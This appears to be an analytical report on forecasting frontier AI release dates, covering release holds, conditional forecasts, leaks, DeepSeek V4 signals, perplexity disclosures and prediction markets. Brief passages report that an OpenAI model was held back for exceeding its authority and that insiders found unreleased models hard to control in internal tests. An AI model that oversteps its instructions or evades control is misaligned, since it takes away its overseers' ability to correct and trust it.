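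There are five rough figures for the length of a release hold: the 13, 27 and 50 days at OpenAI and two cases at Anthropic. Tech Trenches says that Amodei acknowledged holding back Mythos for about four months, from February to June 2026, although selected outsiders had access from April. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure whether the new technology was safe. The five holds average about 78 days, with a standard deviation of about 70, so the example's 90-day gap between the two paths is plausible. However, developers may be more likely to talk about long holds than short ones.

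OpenAI's release dates show surprisingly little effect. The four intervals up to GPT-5.5 included no known hold and averaged 65 days. The three since then each included a known hold or cancellation and averaged 69 days. The interval before GPT-6 Astra was 56 days, shorter than either average. Perhaps OpenAI would have released models faster than before without the holds, or perhaps it did much of the extra safety work while the models were still in training. Three intervals are too few to tell, but they suggest that an announced pause does not always produce a visible gap.

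Astra also shows that the forecast depends on the date from which the wait is counted. If it is counted from the announcement on 7 August, the example gives only a 5% chance of release within 27 days on the ordinary path and 2% on the held path. But the capability came before the announcement, and the company may already have been preparing the launch for weeks. A forecaster who counts from a public announcement should therefore use a distribution with shorter waits than one who can count from the capability's arrival.

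### Reported debates and announced policies

By late November, people inside the companies were debating decisions larger than any of those holds. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI employees sound alarm*, that they were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models internal, and even whether to train new models at all. Sources told Mills that unreleased models were much more powerful than the public ones and had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the control problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

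The companies' on-the-record statements were more limited. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned the pretraining delay. Neither announced a general halt. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the most powerful systems until reliable means of controlling them exist, but Exame notes that this was a proposal and did not commit anyone to stopping. On 23 November, OpenAI put another version of GPT-6.2 Sol into ChatGPT.

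A forecaster should treat OpenAI's new requirements separately from the debate over keeping models internal. The requirements are announced policy, so they belong in the forecast of every future OpenAI model, as a greater chance of a hold and perhaps a longer ordinary path. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. The debate is evidence about a decision that nobody has made. It should raise the chance of "never" for the next generation, but sources worried about safety may be more willing to talk to a journalist, so the number of alarmed employees in the report doesn't give a probability.

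How much this matters depends on where the chance of "never" starts:

| Chance of no release | Median lag | Chance of release within 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 days | 83% |
| 20% | 77 days | 74% |
| 40% | About 125 days | 55% |
| 50% or more | None | 46% or less |

The median hardly changes as the probability of cancellation rises from 10% to 20%, but moves quickly above that. A forecaster who publishes only a median could double the probability they assign to cancellation while their published forecast barely changes.

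According to the Axios report, some insiders see a solution in keeping the most advanced models within the companies and giving outsiders products based on them for business, science or mathematics. This fits neither "released" nor "never released", because people could benefit from a capability without access to the model itself. Forecasters need to decide beforehand whether such a product would count.

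### Forecasts that assume full speed

Forecasters can respond to hidden decisions by leaving deliberate slowdowns out of their forecasts. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said that its forecasts would now be "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". It admitted that it had been unclear before. Its supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, but the authors had thought little about this and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Different authors may therefore have been answering different questions when they gave their earlier dates.

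The authors think the conditional forecast is more informative than one that guesses how likely various slowdowns are, and there is a good case for this. Someone who understands training runs may have no particular insight into how executives or governments will behave, and if a forecast combines both subjects into a single date, readers can't tell which one the forecaster got wrong. Keeping the condition fixed also makes successive forecasts comparable, because the date then moves in response to technical evidence rather than a change of government.

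Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts. A government considering a limit on training has to know what would happen without one. If a forecast already includes a 40% chance that the government will act, it is partly a prediction of the government's own decision. An alarming forecast can also persuade developers to slow down. If the capability then arrives late, the forecast was useful even though its date was wrong.

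The condition has already failed, because OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to go slower than they could have in 2026. A late milestone could therefore be due to an error in the technical forecast, the pauses, or both, and a forecaster can always blame the pauses. Readers also tend to drop conditions when they repeat a date, as happened with the 2047 date from the AI Impacts survey.

"Technically feasible" is also hard to define. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not stay within its authority. An assistant that exceeds its instructions is both a safety problem and a worse product. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures authors, thinks alignment could plausibly become the bottleneck for an Automated Coder, because a company won't replace its human engineers with AIs it can't trust. If so, time spent on alignment could be a deliberate slowdown or part of the fastest route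 to the milestone.

Forecasters who predict what will actually happen avoid that argument. Their questions, such as those behind market odds on GPT-6, resolve on real dates whatever the cause, so others can score the results. Anyone who must have defences ready before attackers get a new model needs this kind of date, since a delay gives them more time whether a broken chip or a cautious executive caused it. But these forecasters must put numbers on decisions that nobody has made yet. Two people can also give the same date for opposite reasons, if one expects slow technical progress with no deliberate delays and the other expects fast progress with long delays.

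### Adding holds to a conditional forecast

The two kinds of forecast are compatible, because the mixture turns one into the other. Suppose a forecaster starting in January 2027 gives the second column below for a capability milestone if everyone goes at full speed. They then assign a 50% chance to no deliberate slowdown, 35% to holds across the leading developers that cost a year in total, and 15% to government limits that cost three years. The chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2029 is:

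0.5 × 68% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.15 × 0% = 52%

The 50% is the full-speed figure for one year earlier, and the 0% is the figure for three years earlier, before the forecast begins.

| By the end of | Full speed | With possible slowdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 10% |
| 2028 | 50% | 32% |
| 2029 | 68% | 52% |
| 2030 | 78% | 66% |

The median moves from the end of 2028 to about the end of November 2029. The probabilities are invented, and a year is far longer than any known training pause of 2026. A reader who disagrees with the 35% can change it and keep the technical forecast, which isn't possible with a single published date.

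Slowdowns matter less to forecasts for distant dates. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, both assuming development at full speed. If his probability rises evenly between those dates, it is 72% in January 2033. A two-year slowdown would reduce the 2035 figure to that level, so a 30% chance of one would lower it only to about 78%.

Which holds a forecast should include depends on the event being forecast. A company that keeps a finished model internal delays the model's release but not the capability milestone, which the company has already reached. The Automated Coder milestone is a capability milestone, since it concerns the coding AIs that a company uses itself. Its forecast should include only holds that slow training or research and begin before the milestone arrives.

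Competition limits how long a hold by one company can delay a capability milestone, because any developer's system can be the first to reach it. If the leader stops for a year and a rival is three months behind, the milestone is reached three months later than it would have been. Amodei said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition doesn't limit the delay for a named model, because no rival can release it instead.

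Forecasters can also count the same hold twice. OpenAI's past release intervals already include the August slowdown and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, so a forecast based on all of them allows for holds at about the recent rate. Adding a separate 25% chance of a hold would make the forecast date too late unless the forecaster expects more holds than before. Forecasts based on capability trends can also double-count holds, because a pause in training lowers the measured rate of progress.

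A full-speed forecast can remain testable if its author states beforehand which actions count as a slowdown and how much time each one adds to the deadline. One possible rule adds a day for each day that all the leading developers pause their main training runs. Under that rule, OpenAI's two-week pause would not extend the deadline while its rivals kept training, so a forecaster couldn't use it to excuse a milestone that arrived a year late.

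## Reading outside signs of a private schedule

A forecaster who can't see a developer's plans can look for outside signs of them, such as a new model name in a software catalogue or a news report that gives a launch date. The more often a sign appears when no release is coming, the less it should change the forecast.

### How much to change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

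odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the sign is if a release is coming as it is if one isn't. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a release this month at 20%, which is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Then a sign appears that is three times as likely before a release as otherwise. Multiplying the odds by three gives 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%.

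The absence of a sign is also evidence. If this one appears before 60% of releases and in 20% of other months, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5, and the forecast falls from 20% to 11%.

A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the forecast from 43% to 69%. But if the second sign is a news report copied from the first, its likelihood ratio has to be conditional on the first report. If other outlets repeat 90% of such stories whether they are true or false, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 43%. If they repeat 90% of true stories and 85% of false ones, the forecast rises to 44%.

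Coverage of the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how easily copies of one report can be mistaken for independent confirmation. On 2 March 2026, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek would release its V4 model that week, but DeepSeek released nothing in that time. TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026) summarised the story and credited the Financial Times, and The Independent's *DeepSeek to release long-awaited AI model to challenge ChatGPT* (2026) repeated it. AIScroll's *DeepSeek V4 Ready for Launch* then presented TechNode's summary as separate information from inside DeepSeek. A reader who treated three of these reports as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would have raised the probability of a release that week from 20% to 87%, when the one original report justified 43%.

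DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 on 24 April, in a larger version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. Anyone could use it, so a forecasting question about general access would have resolved that day. DeepSeek released the official version of Flash on 31 July and of Pro on 13 August, according to its *Change Log* (2026).

### Data centres, chips and power

Physical evidence is the hardest kind to fake or withdraw because chips and buildings cost so much. It can appear months or years before a model does, and the hardware limits how large a training run can be. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the site can run at most 50,000 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations takes 93 days, or 185 days if half the chips are serving customers. An outside observer can estimate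 the site's power but usually not how its chips are split between training and customers, or when the run began.

The chips behind V4 are in dispute. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia chips, which the US bans from export to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems farfetched", according to The Standard's *Waiting for DeepSeek new model to test Chinas AI ambitions* (2026). A US official also told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* notes that Reuters couldn't learn how the official knew. If true, the claims show that DeepSeek had the means to train a large model, but not when the model would arrive.

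Preparations to run a finished model for customers come closer to the launch. DeepSeek gave the Chinese chipmaker Huawei an early copy of V4 and several weeks to adapt its software. The press knew by early March, more than seven weeks before the preview, that US chipmakers had not received a copy. In April, three weeks before the preview, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) relayed a report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's upcoming chips to prepare for V4. Orders that large are stronger evidence than a rumoured date, although the buyers could also use the chips for other models.

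The Huawei work made an eventual launch more likely, but it was also a reason to expect a delay. DeepSeek had spent months with Huawei and another chip designer rewriting parts of the model's code, and Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told AFP that this kind of re-engineering can slow development.

A state that conceals an AI programme is harder to assess, but estimates of its chips and electricity can still rule out some early dates. If the state can have at most 100,000 chips of the kind in the example, a training run ten times larger than the example's would take about 15 months, so a forecaster can exclude earlier dates for a model that needs such a run. This works only if the estimate includes smuggled and domestically made chips.

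Outside estimates can't rule out a smaller programme. In the example, five thousand chips would draw about 10 megawatts, little enough to hide inside an ordinary commercial data centre. Outside estimates also can't show what the chips are computing. If better training methods let a state reach a capability with a tenth of the expected computing power, its buildings will look no different. Physical traces can mislead the people who study them, as happened with the Soviet atomic bomb.

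A search that finds nothing should therefore change the forecast only slightly. If analysts would detect a concealed programme 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability that it exists from 20% to about 15%. Analysts might learn more from employees than from buildings, but a state can restrict employees. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek, a private company, had forbidden some of its AI researchers and developers to travel abroad.

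### Names in software

Because software has to refer to a model by some name, the name can become visible before the announcement. Willison (2026) noted on 12 August, in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, that the new Pro model was already available on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models, although DeepSeek had no obvious announcement page. DeepSeek announced the model on 13 August, so the listing gave at most a day's warning, and perhaps only hours, depending on time zones.

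Names that appear earlier are less reliable. According to TechBriefly's *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent Hunyuan AI model set for April launch* (2026), "V4 Lite" appeared on DeepSeek's website on 9 March, 46 days before the preview. DeepSeek's change log has no model of that name, but a smaller V4 was released as Flash. The name correctly suggested a family of models but gave little indication of when they would be released.

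A model's name can also contain what looks like a launch date. *DeepSeek计划2026年9月10日前后发布V4.1 Flash模型，称其全面超越V4 Pro* (金融界, 2026), an AI-generated digest of Chinese reports, describes a test model that DeepSeek offered developers in September under a name ending in "expires-on-0910". DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash on 10 September. An earlier expiry date in DeepSeek's change log did not coincide with a launch. DeepSeek put a special version of V3.2 at a web address that expired on 15 December 2025, but launched nothing that day, and the log's next entry is the V4 preview, four months later.

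Documentation can also produce false alarms. Because DeepSeek's documentation now listed V4 Pro and Flash as its primary models, Park (2026) declared in *DeepSeek V4's Silent GA* that V4 had moved from preview to general availability on 17 July. DeepSeek's own log dates the official release of Flash two weeks later and that of Pro almost four weeks later.

### Unnamed models on public sites

Developers sometimes put a model on a public site without saying who made it, to collect unbiased reactions. Its appearance shows that somebody has a working model, often shortly before launch, but it is hard to tell whose it is.

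An anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, and many people took it for DeepSeek V4. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* lists the clues. The model described itself as Chinese, its training data ended in May 2025, as did that of DeepSeek's chatbot, and its size and the amount of text it could handle resembled what Chinese media expected of V4. A week later, the phone and car maker Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro. Pony Alpha, an anonymous model from February, was identified after five days as the work of another Chinese developer, Zhipu.

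The clues were weak evidence that the model was DeepSeek's because they fitted several developers. Suppose DeepSeek was one of five equally likely makers, and the clues were certain to fit a model from DeepSeek but had an even chance of fitting a model from any of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the probability that DeepSeek made the model from 20% to only 33%.

A developer can also test a new model under an old name. In November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported a quiet improvement in DeepSeek's V4 Pro as a sign that V4.1 Pro was close. A software developer had found that V4 Pro now passed 32 of his 50 private test tasks, up from 24. If each version had been tested on a separate set of 50 tasks, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Using the same tasks for both makes the result somewhat stronger. Even a real improvement could be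 a minor update, which DeepSeek has often made under an unchanged name.

### Retirement notices

When a developer announces that it will switch off an old model, customers have to rewrite their software, so the notice suggests that a replacement exists or will exist soon. But the developer can time the notice to suit itself and can easily withdraw it.

DeepSeek gave three months' notice that it would retire two older model names on 24 July. It published the notice on the same day as the V4 preview, so the notice couldn't help anyone predict the preview. Someone who expected the official V4 by the retirement date would have been a week early for Flash and almost three weeks early for Pro.

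A later notice was more misleading. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all V4 Pro requests to the cheaper V4.1 Flash until V4.1 Pro launched. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that V4.1 Pro was close, because companies don't like to leave a gap at the top of their range. In its log for the same date, DeepSeek said it would keep V4 Pro running after all because users wanted it. As of its 13 November entry, the log still did not list V4.1 Pro.

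### Press leaks

Leaks are the only common sign that includes a date. Journalists had been predicting DeepSeek's V4 since 9 January, when The Information reported that it would come within weeks. According to Digital Today, the report said DeepSeek was aiming for mid-February, around the Lunar New Year, but the schedule could change. In CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026), Reuters repeated the February date and said it could not immediately verify it.

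Two predictions in April came from sources closer to the company. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) relayed a Chinese report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told staff to expect V4 late that month. Ten days later, CnTechPost's *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following researcher's tweet* (2026) narrowed the date to the week of 20 April.

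DeepSeek itself then set a mid-July target for the official version, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). After mid-July passed without a launch, The Standard's *DeepSeek to launch V4 model as early as Monday* gave a new date.

| Reported | Source | Predicted launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | The Information | Mid-February | Preview over nine weeks late |
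| 2 March | Financial Times, via TechNode | That week | Preview almost seven weeks late |
| 16 March | Whale Lab, via TechBriefly | April | Correct |
| 3 April | The Information | Next few weeks | Correct |
| 10 April | Chinese press, via CnTechPost | Late April | Correct |
| 20 April | CnTechPost | That week | Correct |
| 29 June | DeepSeek, via TechNode | Mid-July, official version | Flash two weeks late, Pro four |
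| About 19 July | The Standard | As early as 20 July, official version | Flash 11 days later, Pro 24 |

The first two leaks may have described DeepSeek's plans accurately. Qu reports in *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* that the company repeatedly delayed a major update. By April it had probably settled on a date, which would explain why the later reports turned out better. Those reports were also easier to get right, because people who keep predicting a release "soon" are eventually correct.

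Reports that named a specific week allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. DeepSeek launched a main V4 or V4.1 model in four of the 44 weeks from 9 January to 13 November. Reports had predicted a launch in two of those four weeks (the weeks of 20 April and 7 September) and in three of the other 40 (the weeks of 2 March, 20 July and 9 November, the last when 快科技 passed on hopes of V4.1 Pro). Launch weeks were therefore (2 ÷ 4) ÷ (3 ÷ 40) = 6.7 times as likely as other weeks to have such a report. However, the September report, from 金融界, only relayed DeepSeek's own announcement, a day ahead, that it planned to launch V4.1 Flash around 10 September. Counting only unofficial reports lowers the ratio to (1 ÷ 4) ÷ (3 ÷ 40) = 3.3. So these reports were informative even though most were wrong, but with only four launches, one report can double the estimate.

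People who leak may have something to gain from the story. DeepSeek was looking for its first outside investment that April, and investors had said they would tie its valuation to the performance of its latest models. That gave people around the company a reason to talk up V4, though there is no evidence that they did. People with inside knowledge can also reveal a schedule by trading on it.

### Executives' statements and company targets

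Executives know more than leakers do, but they risk little by making a statement and can revise it at will. Liang's reported remark to staff was right two weeks ahead, but DeepSeek's public target, set about as far ahead, was wrong. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026) notes that the July release was late and lacked the Pro model. When DeepSeek launched the preview, it had asked readers to rely only on its official accounts for news. Anyone who did so would have avoided the false alarms of February and March, but would have missed the correct reports in April and believed the July target.

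A statement is more trustworthy when the company is legally liable for it, so forecasters should give a share prospectus more weight than an interview or an essay. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to "pace the frontier". Anthropic's share prospectus, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", although it sounds like a hint about them.

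Another problem with long-range targets is that the company itself may decide whether it has met them. OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and then judged that it had done so. It also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A target like this has some predictive value because the company can direct staff and computing power towards it. But a company that judges its own success can also interpret the goal loosely. Suppose an outsider thinks OpenAI has an even chance of meeting a strict version of the first goal on time, and that OpenAI is 95% likely to claim success if it does and 50% likely to claim it after a near miss. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raises the outsider's estimate only to 66%. An on-time announcement is more likely than an on-time capability, so a forecasting question about March 2028 needs to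 state which one counts.

Targets are still easier to check than executives' looser predictions. For example, almost any outcome could satisfy the 2025 prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of "substantial progress" on autonomous AI research by the end of the decade (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*).

### Announcing early to gain an advantage

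A company may also announce a product before it is ready because a rival may stay out of a market if it expects a strong product there soon. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied this in the software industry, where products that arrive long after their announced date, or never, are called vaporware. These delays can be deliberate, though some are honest mistakes.

The same incentive exists in AI. A customer who expects V4 next month has less reason to sign up with a competitor today, and an investor may pay more for a company with a major launch ahead. The benefit shrinks if the company is often late, because customers stop waiting. A developer with a good record therefore has more to lose from a false date, so a forecaster can assign its announcements a higher likelihood ratio.

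DeepSeek missed its July target for Flash by only two weeks, which ordinary development problems can easily explain, so the delay doesn't show an intention to mislead. Repeated announcements soon after rivals' launches, followed by long delays, would be stronger evidence. Internal documents could also show that a company never expected to meet an early date, but outsiders rarely see them.

### What OpenAI disclosed about pretraining

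In November 2026 OpenAI published a kind of evidence that developers normally keep private. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gave figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A lower log-perplexity is better. OpenAI measured it on text from its internal code that had been kept out of training. The middle column below converts each figure into the typical probability of the correct token, e^(−log-perplexity), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

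| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | An internal model: groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The disclosure has some credibility because it helps OpenAI's competitors, who, as Pachocki acknowledged, get a clearer picture of the company's position. Microsoft then reported 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base on the same test and said this was in the same range as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's figure gives outsiders a first direct comparison between two companies, though it doesn't confirm OpenAI's scores.

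The forecast date for log-perplexity to reach 0.70 depends on where the trend starts. Both estimates here assume that OpenAI had the 0.76 model by 30 September 2026, the date on one of its mathematical manuscripts. Since GPT-4's release in March 2023, log-perplexity had then fallen by 0.15 in about 42 months, and at that rate it would reach 0.70 around the end of February 2028. If GPT-5.6 Sol was at 0.82 when it became generally available on 9 July, the latest fall of 0.06 took less than three months, and another fall of that size at the same rate would bring log-perplexity to 0.70 before the end of December 2026. The faster rate is probably exaggerated, because it compares a public release with an internal model.

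The trend was also very uneven. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and then a steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. A forecaster who had the data up to the end of 2025 would probably have predicted slow progress in 2026. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and a smaller part of it to AI doing the research. The recent rate won't last if the investments produced a single jump, but it could increase if AI's contribution grows. Pachocki thinks a rush of advances in pretraining is conceivable "as soon as 2027", but he gives no probability.

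Predicting capabilities from log-perplexity is harder still. Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68–0.70. Log-perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that period by learning to reason.

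Some text is impossible to predict, so the score has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Equal drops in the score may therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

OpenAI's published figures are most useful for detecting a gap between internal and public models. Thezvi notes that the graph includes an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2, so forecasters no longer have to guess whether one exists. If OpenAI keeps publishing the series, forecasters could also spot a slowdown in pretraining before it affects public products. The figures don't include a release date, and OpenAI may keep a model with a better score internal.

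Perplexity would also help define the temporary limits on powerful systems that Pachocki has called for, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he named no first limit and no date. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70, the trend could help predict when they would reach it, but the date of the next model beyond that limit would depend on progress in safety research and on when the companies judged that progress sufficient.

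## Prediction markets and traders with inside knowledge

An employee who knows a launch date can reveal it by betting on it. On Polymarket, a typical contract pays $1 if a developer releases a model by a stated deadline and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the contract costs 40 cents. A trader who thinks the release has a 50% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and one who thinks it has a 30% chance expects to gain 10 cents by betting against it. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down, so people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance.

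A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar that arrives in four and a half months is worth 98.5 cents now, so a price of 84 cents implies a probability of about 85%. The payout also depends on a ruling about whether the event happened. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?*, a page on a site that tracks Polymarket prices, explains that holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide ambiguous cases.

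### From a series of deadlines to a distribution

Contracts with different deadlines together give a whole distribution. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) had five deadlines for the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Subtracting each price from the next gives the probability of a release between the two deadlines. These were the prices on 14 August, a week after OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release:

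| Deadline | Chance of release by then | Chance since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | 1% | 1% |
| 31 August | 13% | 12% |
| 15 September | 40% | 27% |
| 30 September | 78% | 38% |
| 31 October | 89% | 11% |
| Later or never | | 11% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the median release date is about 19 September and the middle half of the distribution runs from 7 to 29 September. The prices also imply that the chance of OpenAI releasing Astra in a given period, if it hadn't already done so, rose from 31% (27 ÷ 87) for the first half of September to 63% (38 ÷ 60) for the second half.

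A contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline. If the 30 September contract had fallen to 35 cents while the 15 September one stayed at 40, a trader could have bought the later contract for 35 cents and bet against the earlier one for 60. The pair would have cost 95 cents and paid at least $1 whatever OpenAI did. Traders who look for such mistakes help keep the distribution consistent, though in a small market the profit may not be worth their time.

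### How an insider's order changes the price

People who offer to trade with anyone risk trading with someone who knows more than they do. Economists call this adverse selection, and Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of it in 1985.

Suppose a dealer buys and sells contracts on a release by Friday and thinks the chance is 50%. A fifth of the dealer's customers are insiders who know whether the release is coming, and the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. If the release is coming, 60% of orders are purchases (the 20% from insiders plus half of the other 80%). If it isn't, 40% of orders are purchases. A purchase therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 and raises the dealer's estimate from 50% to 60%, while a sale lowers it to 40%.

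A dealer who sold at 50 cents would lose money on average, because buyers are more common when the contract is worth a dollar. The dealer therefore sells at 60 cents and buys at 40, and the difference is called the spread. Out of every 100 buyers, 20 are insiders who each win 40 cents, and the other 80 are ordinary traders who lose an average of 10 cents each. The dealer breaks even, and the ordinary traders pay for the insiders' profits.

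Each further purchase multiplies the odds by 1.5. Once purchases outnumber sales by five, the probability is 88%, even though nobody has announced anything and the dealer still doesn't know which customers were insiders.

A market with too many insiders can fail. If they make up 80% of customers, the dealer has to sell at 90 cents and buy at 10, prices that would drive most ordinary traders away. The insiders then have almost nobody to trade with, and others stop learning from their orders.

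Polymarket traders mostly deal with each other, but anyone who posts an offer is in the dealer's position. But a wide spread isn't always a sign of insiders. On 15 August, the contract on GPT-6 by 15 September was priced at 21 cents, with a spread of 20 cents. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, about 30% of traders would need to know the answer to produce that spread at that price. Lack of interest is a better explanation, because people had traded only $10.64 of the contract since it opened.

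### The GPT-6 markets in 2026

Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* put the chance at 57% on 25 April, with a spread of 22 cents. Over the previous two days, the price had moved between 50 and 74 cents. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, which may have made GPT-6 look further away. But only $141 was traded in a day, so a few small orders could also have caused the swings. The site listed the contract's end date as 30 June, although its rule set the deadline at 30 September.

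By July the price had reached about 78%, according to 商傳媒 SUN MEDIA's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Yahoo Finance story. The article describes a slight fall to 72% around 18 August, but that figure is for Astra. Polymarket opened its Astra contracts only on 1 August, so the July figure must come from the older GPT-6 contract. That contract had fallen much further, to 43 cents in mid-August, according to Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, which shows a drop of 13.5 cents in a day.

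The Astra contract stood at 78% for the same deadline on 14 August, so most of the gap between the two contracts probably reflected doubt about the model's name. The GPT-6 contract required a product with that name or a recognised successor to GPT-5, whereas the Astra contract counted the same model under any name. The prices implied at least a 35% chance that OpenAI would release Astra by 30 September as something other than GPT-6. A trader who thought this unlikely could have bought GPT-6 for 43 cents and bet against Astra for 22 cents. When OpenAI called the model GPT-6 Astra, the pair would have paid $1 on an outlay of 65 cents, before spreads.

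OpenAI's limited rollout could have complicated the result, because neither contract counted a closed beta or other private access. The initial rollout on 3 September therefore probably didn't meet the rule, but the opening to subscribers on 4 September almost certainly did. The one-day difference didn't affect any of the contracts listed here, because none had a deadline between 31 August and 15 September.

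In mid-May, traders in Polymarket's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by...?* put the chance of public access to a new leading model by 30 June at 83%. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to partners four days before the deadline but didn't open it to everyone until nine days after it. Traders who had correctly predicted when the model would be ready still lost, because the limited preview didn't count as public access.

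Applying the contracts' rules to the known release dates gives these results, with a Brier score for each price:

| Date of price | Event | Price | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | GPT-6 by 30 September | 57% | Yes | 0.18 |
| 17 May | New frontier model by 30 June | 83% | No | 0.69 |
| July | GPT-6 by 30 September | 78% | Yes | 0.05 |
| 14 August | Astra by 31 August | 13% | No | 0.02 |
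| 14 August | Astra by 15 September | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| 14 August | Astra by 30 September | 78% | Yes | 0.05 |
| Mid-August | GPT-6 by 30 September | 43% | Yes | 0.32 |
| 15 August | GPT-6 by 15 September | 21% | Yes | 0.62 |
| About 18 August | Astra by 15 September | 59% | Yes | 0.17 |
| About 18 August | Astra by 30 September | 72% | Yes | 0.08 |

The Astra prices of 18 August were fairly good. They implied a median release date before 15 September, while OpenAI was still describing paused work and giving no end date. On Myriad, another prediction market, traders gave a 39% chance to the week from 31 August to 6 September, according to SUN MEDIA, and the release fell in that week. Four days earlier, Polymarket's prices had implied only about a 20% chance of a release by 4 September.

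Nine of the ten scores depend on the same release, so together they are little more than one test. If OpenAI had waited until 18 September, the 40% price for 15 September would have scored 0.16 and the later 59% price 0.35, so the traders would have seemed to become less accurate as they learned more.

A market price may score well without reflecting the judgment of many traders. Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) opened on 4 September, with starting prices that implied a 29% chance of release by 31 October and a 74% chance by 31 December. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, which qualified because the rule counted any Astra model numbered 6.1 or higher. The two prices score 0.08 and 0.07, better than most of those in the table, but people had traded only $1 when the site showed those prices.

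### Suspected and confirmed insider trading

OpenAI has confirmed one case of insider trading. In early 2026, it dismissed an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message from Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the message from a WIRED report. OpenAI named neither the employee nor the bets, so it is unclear whether the confidential information included a release date.

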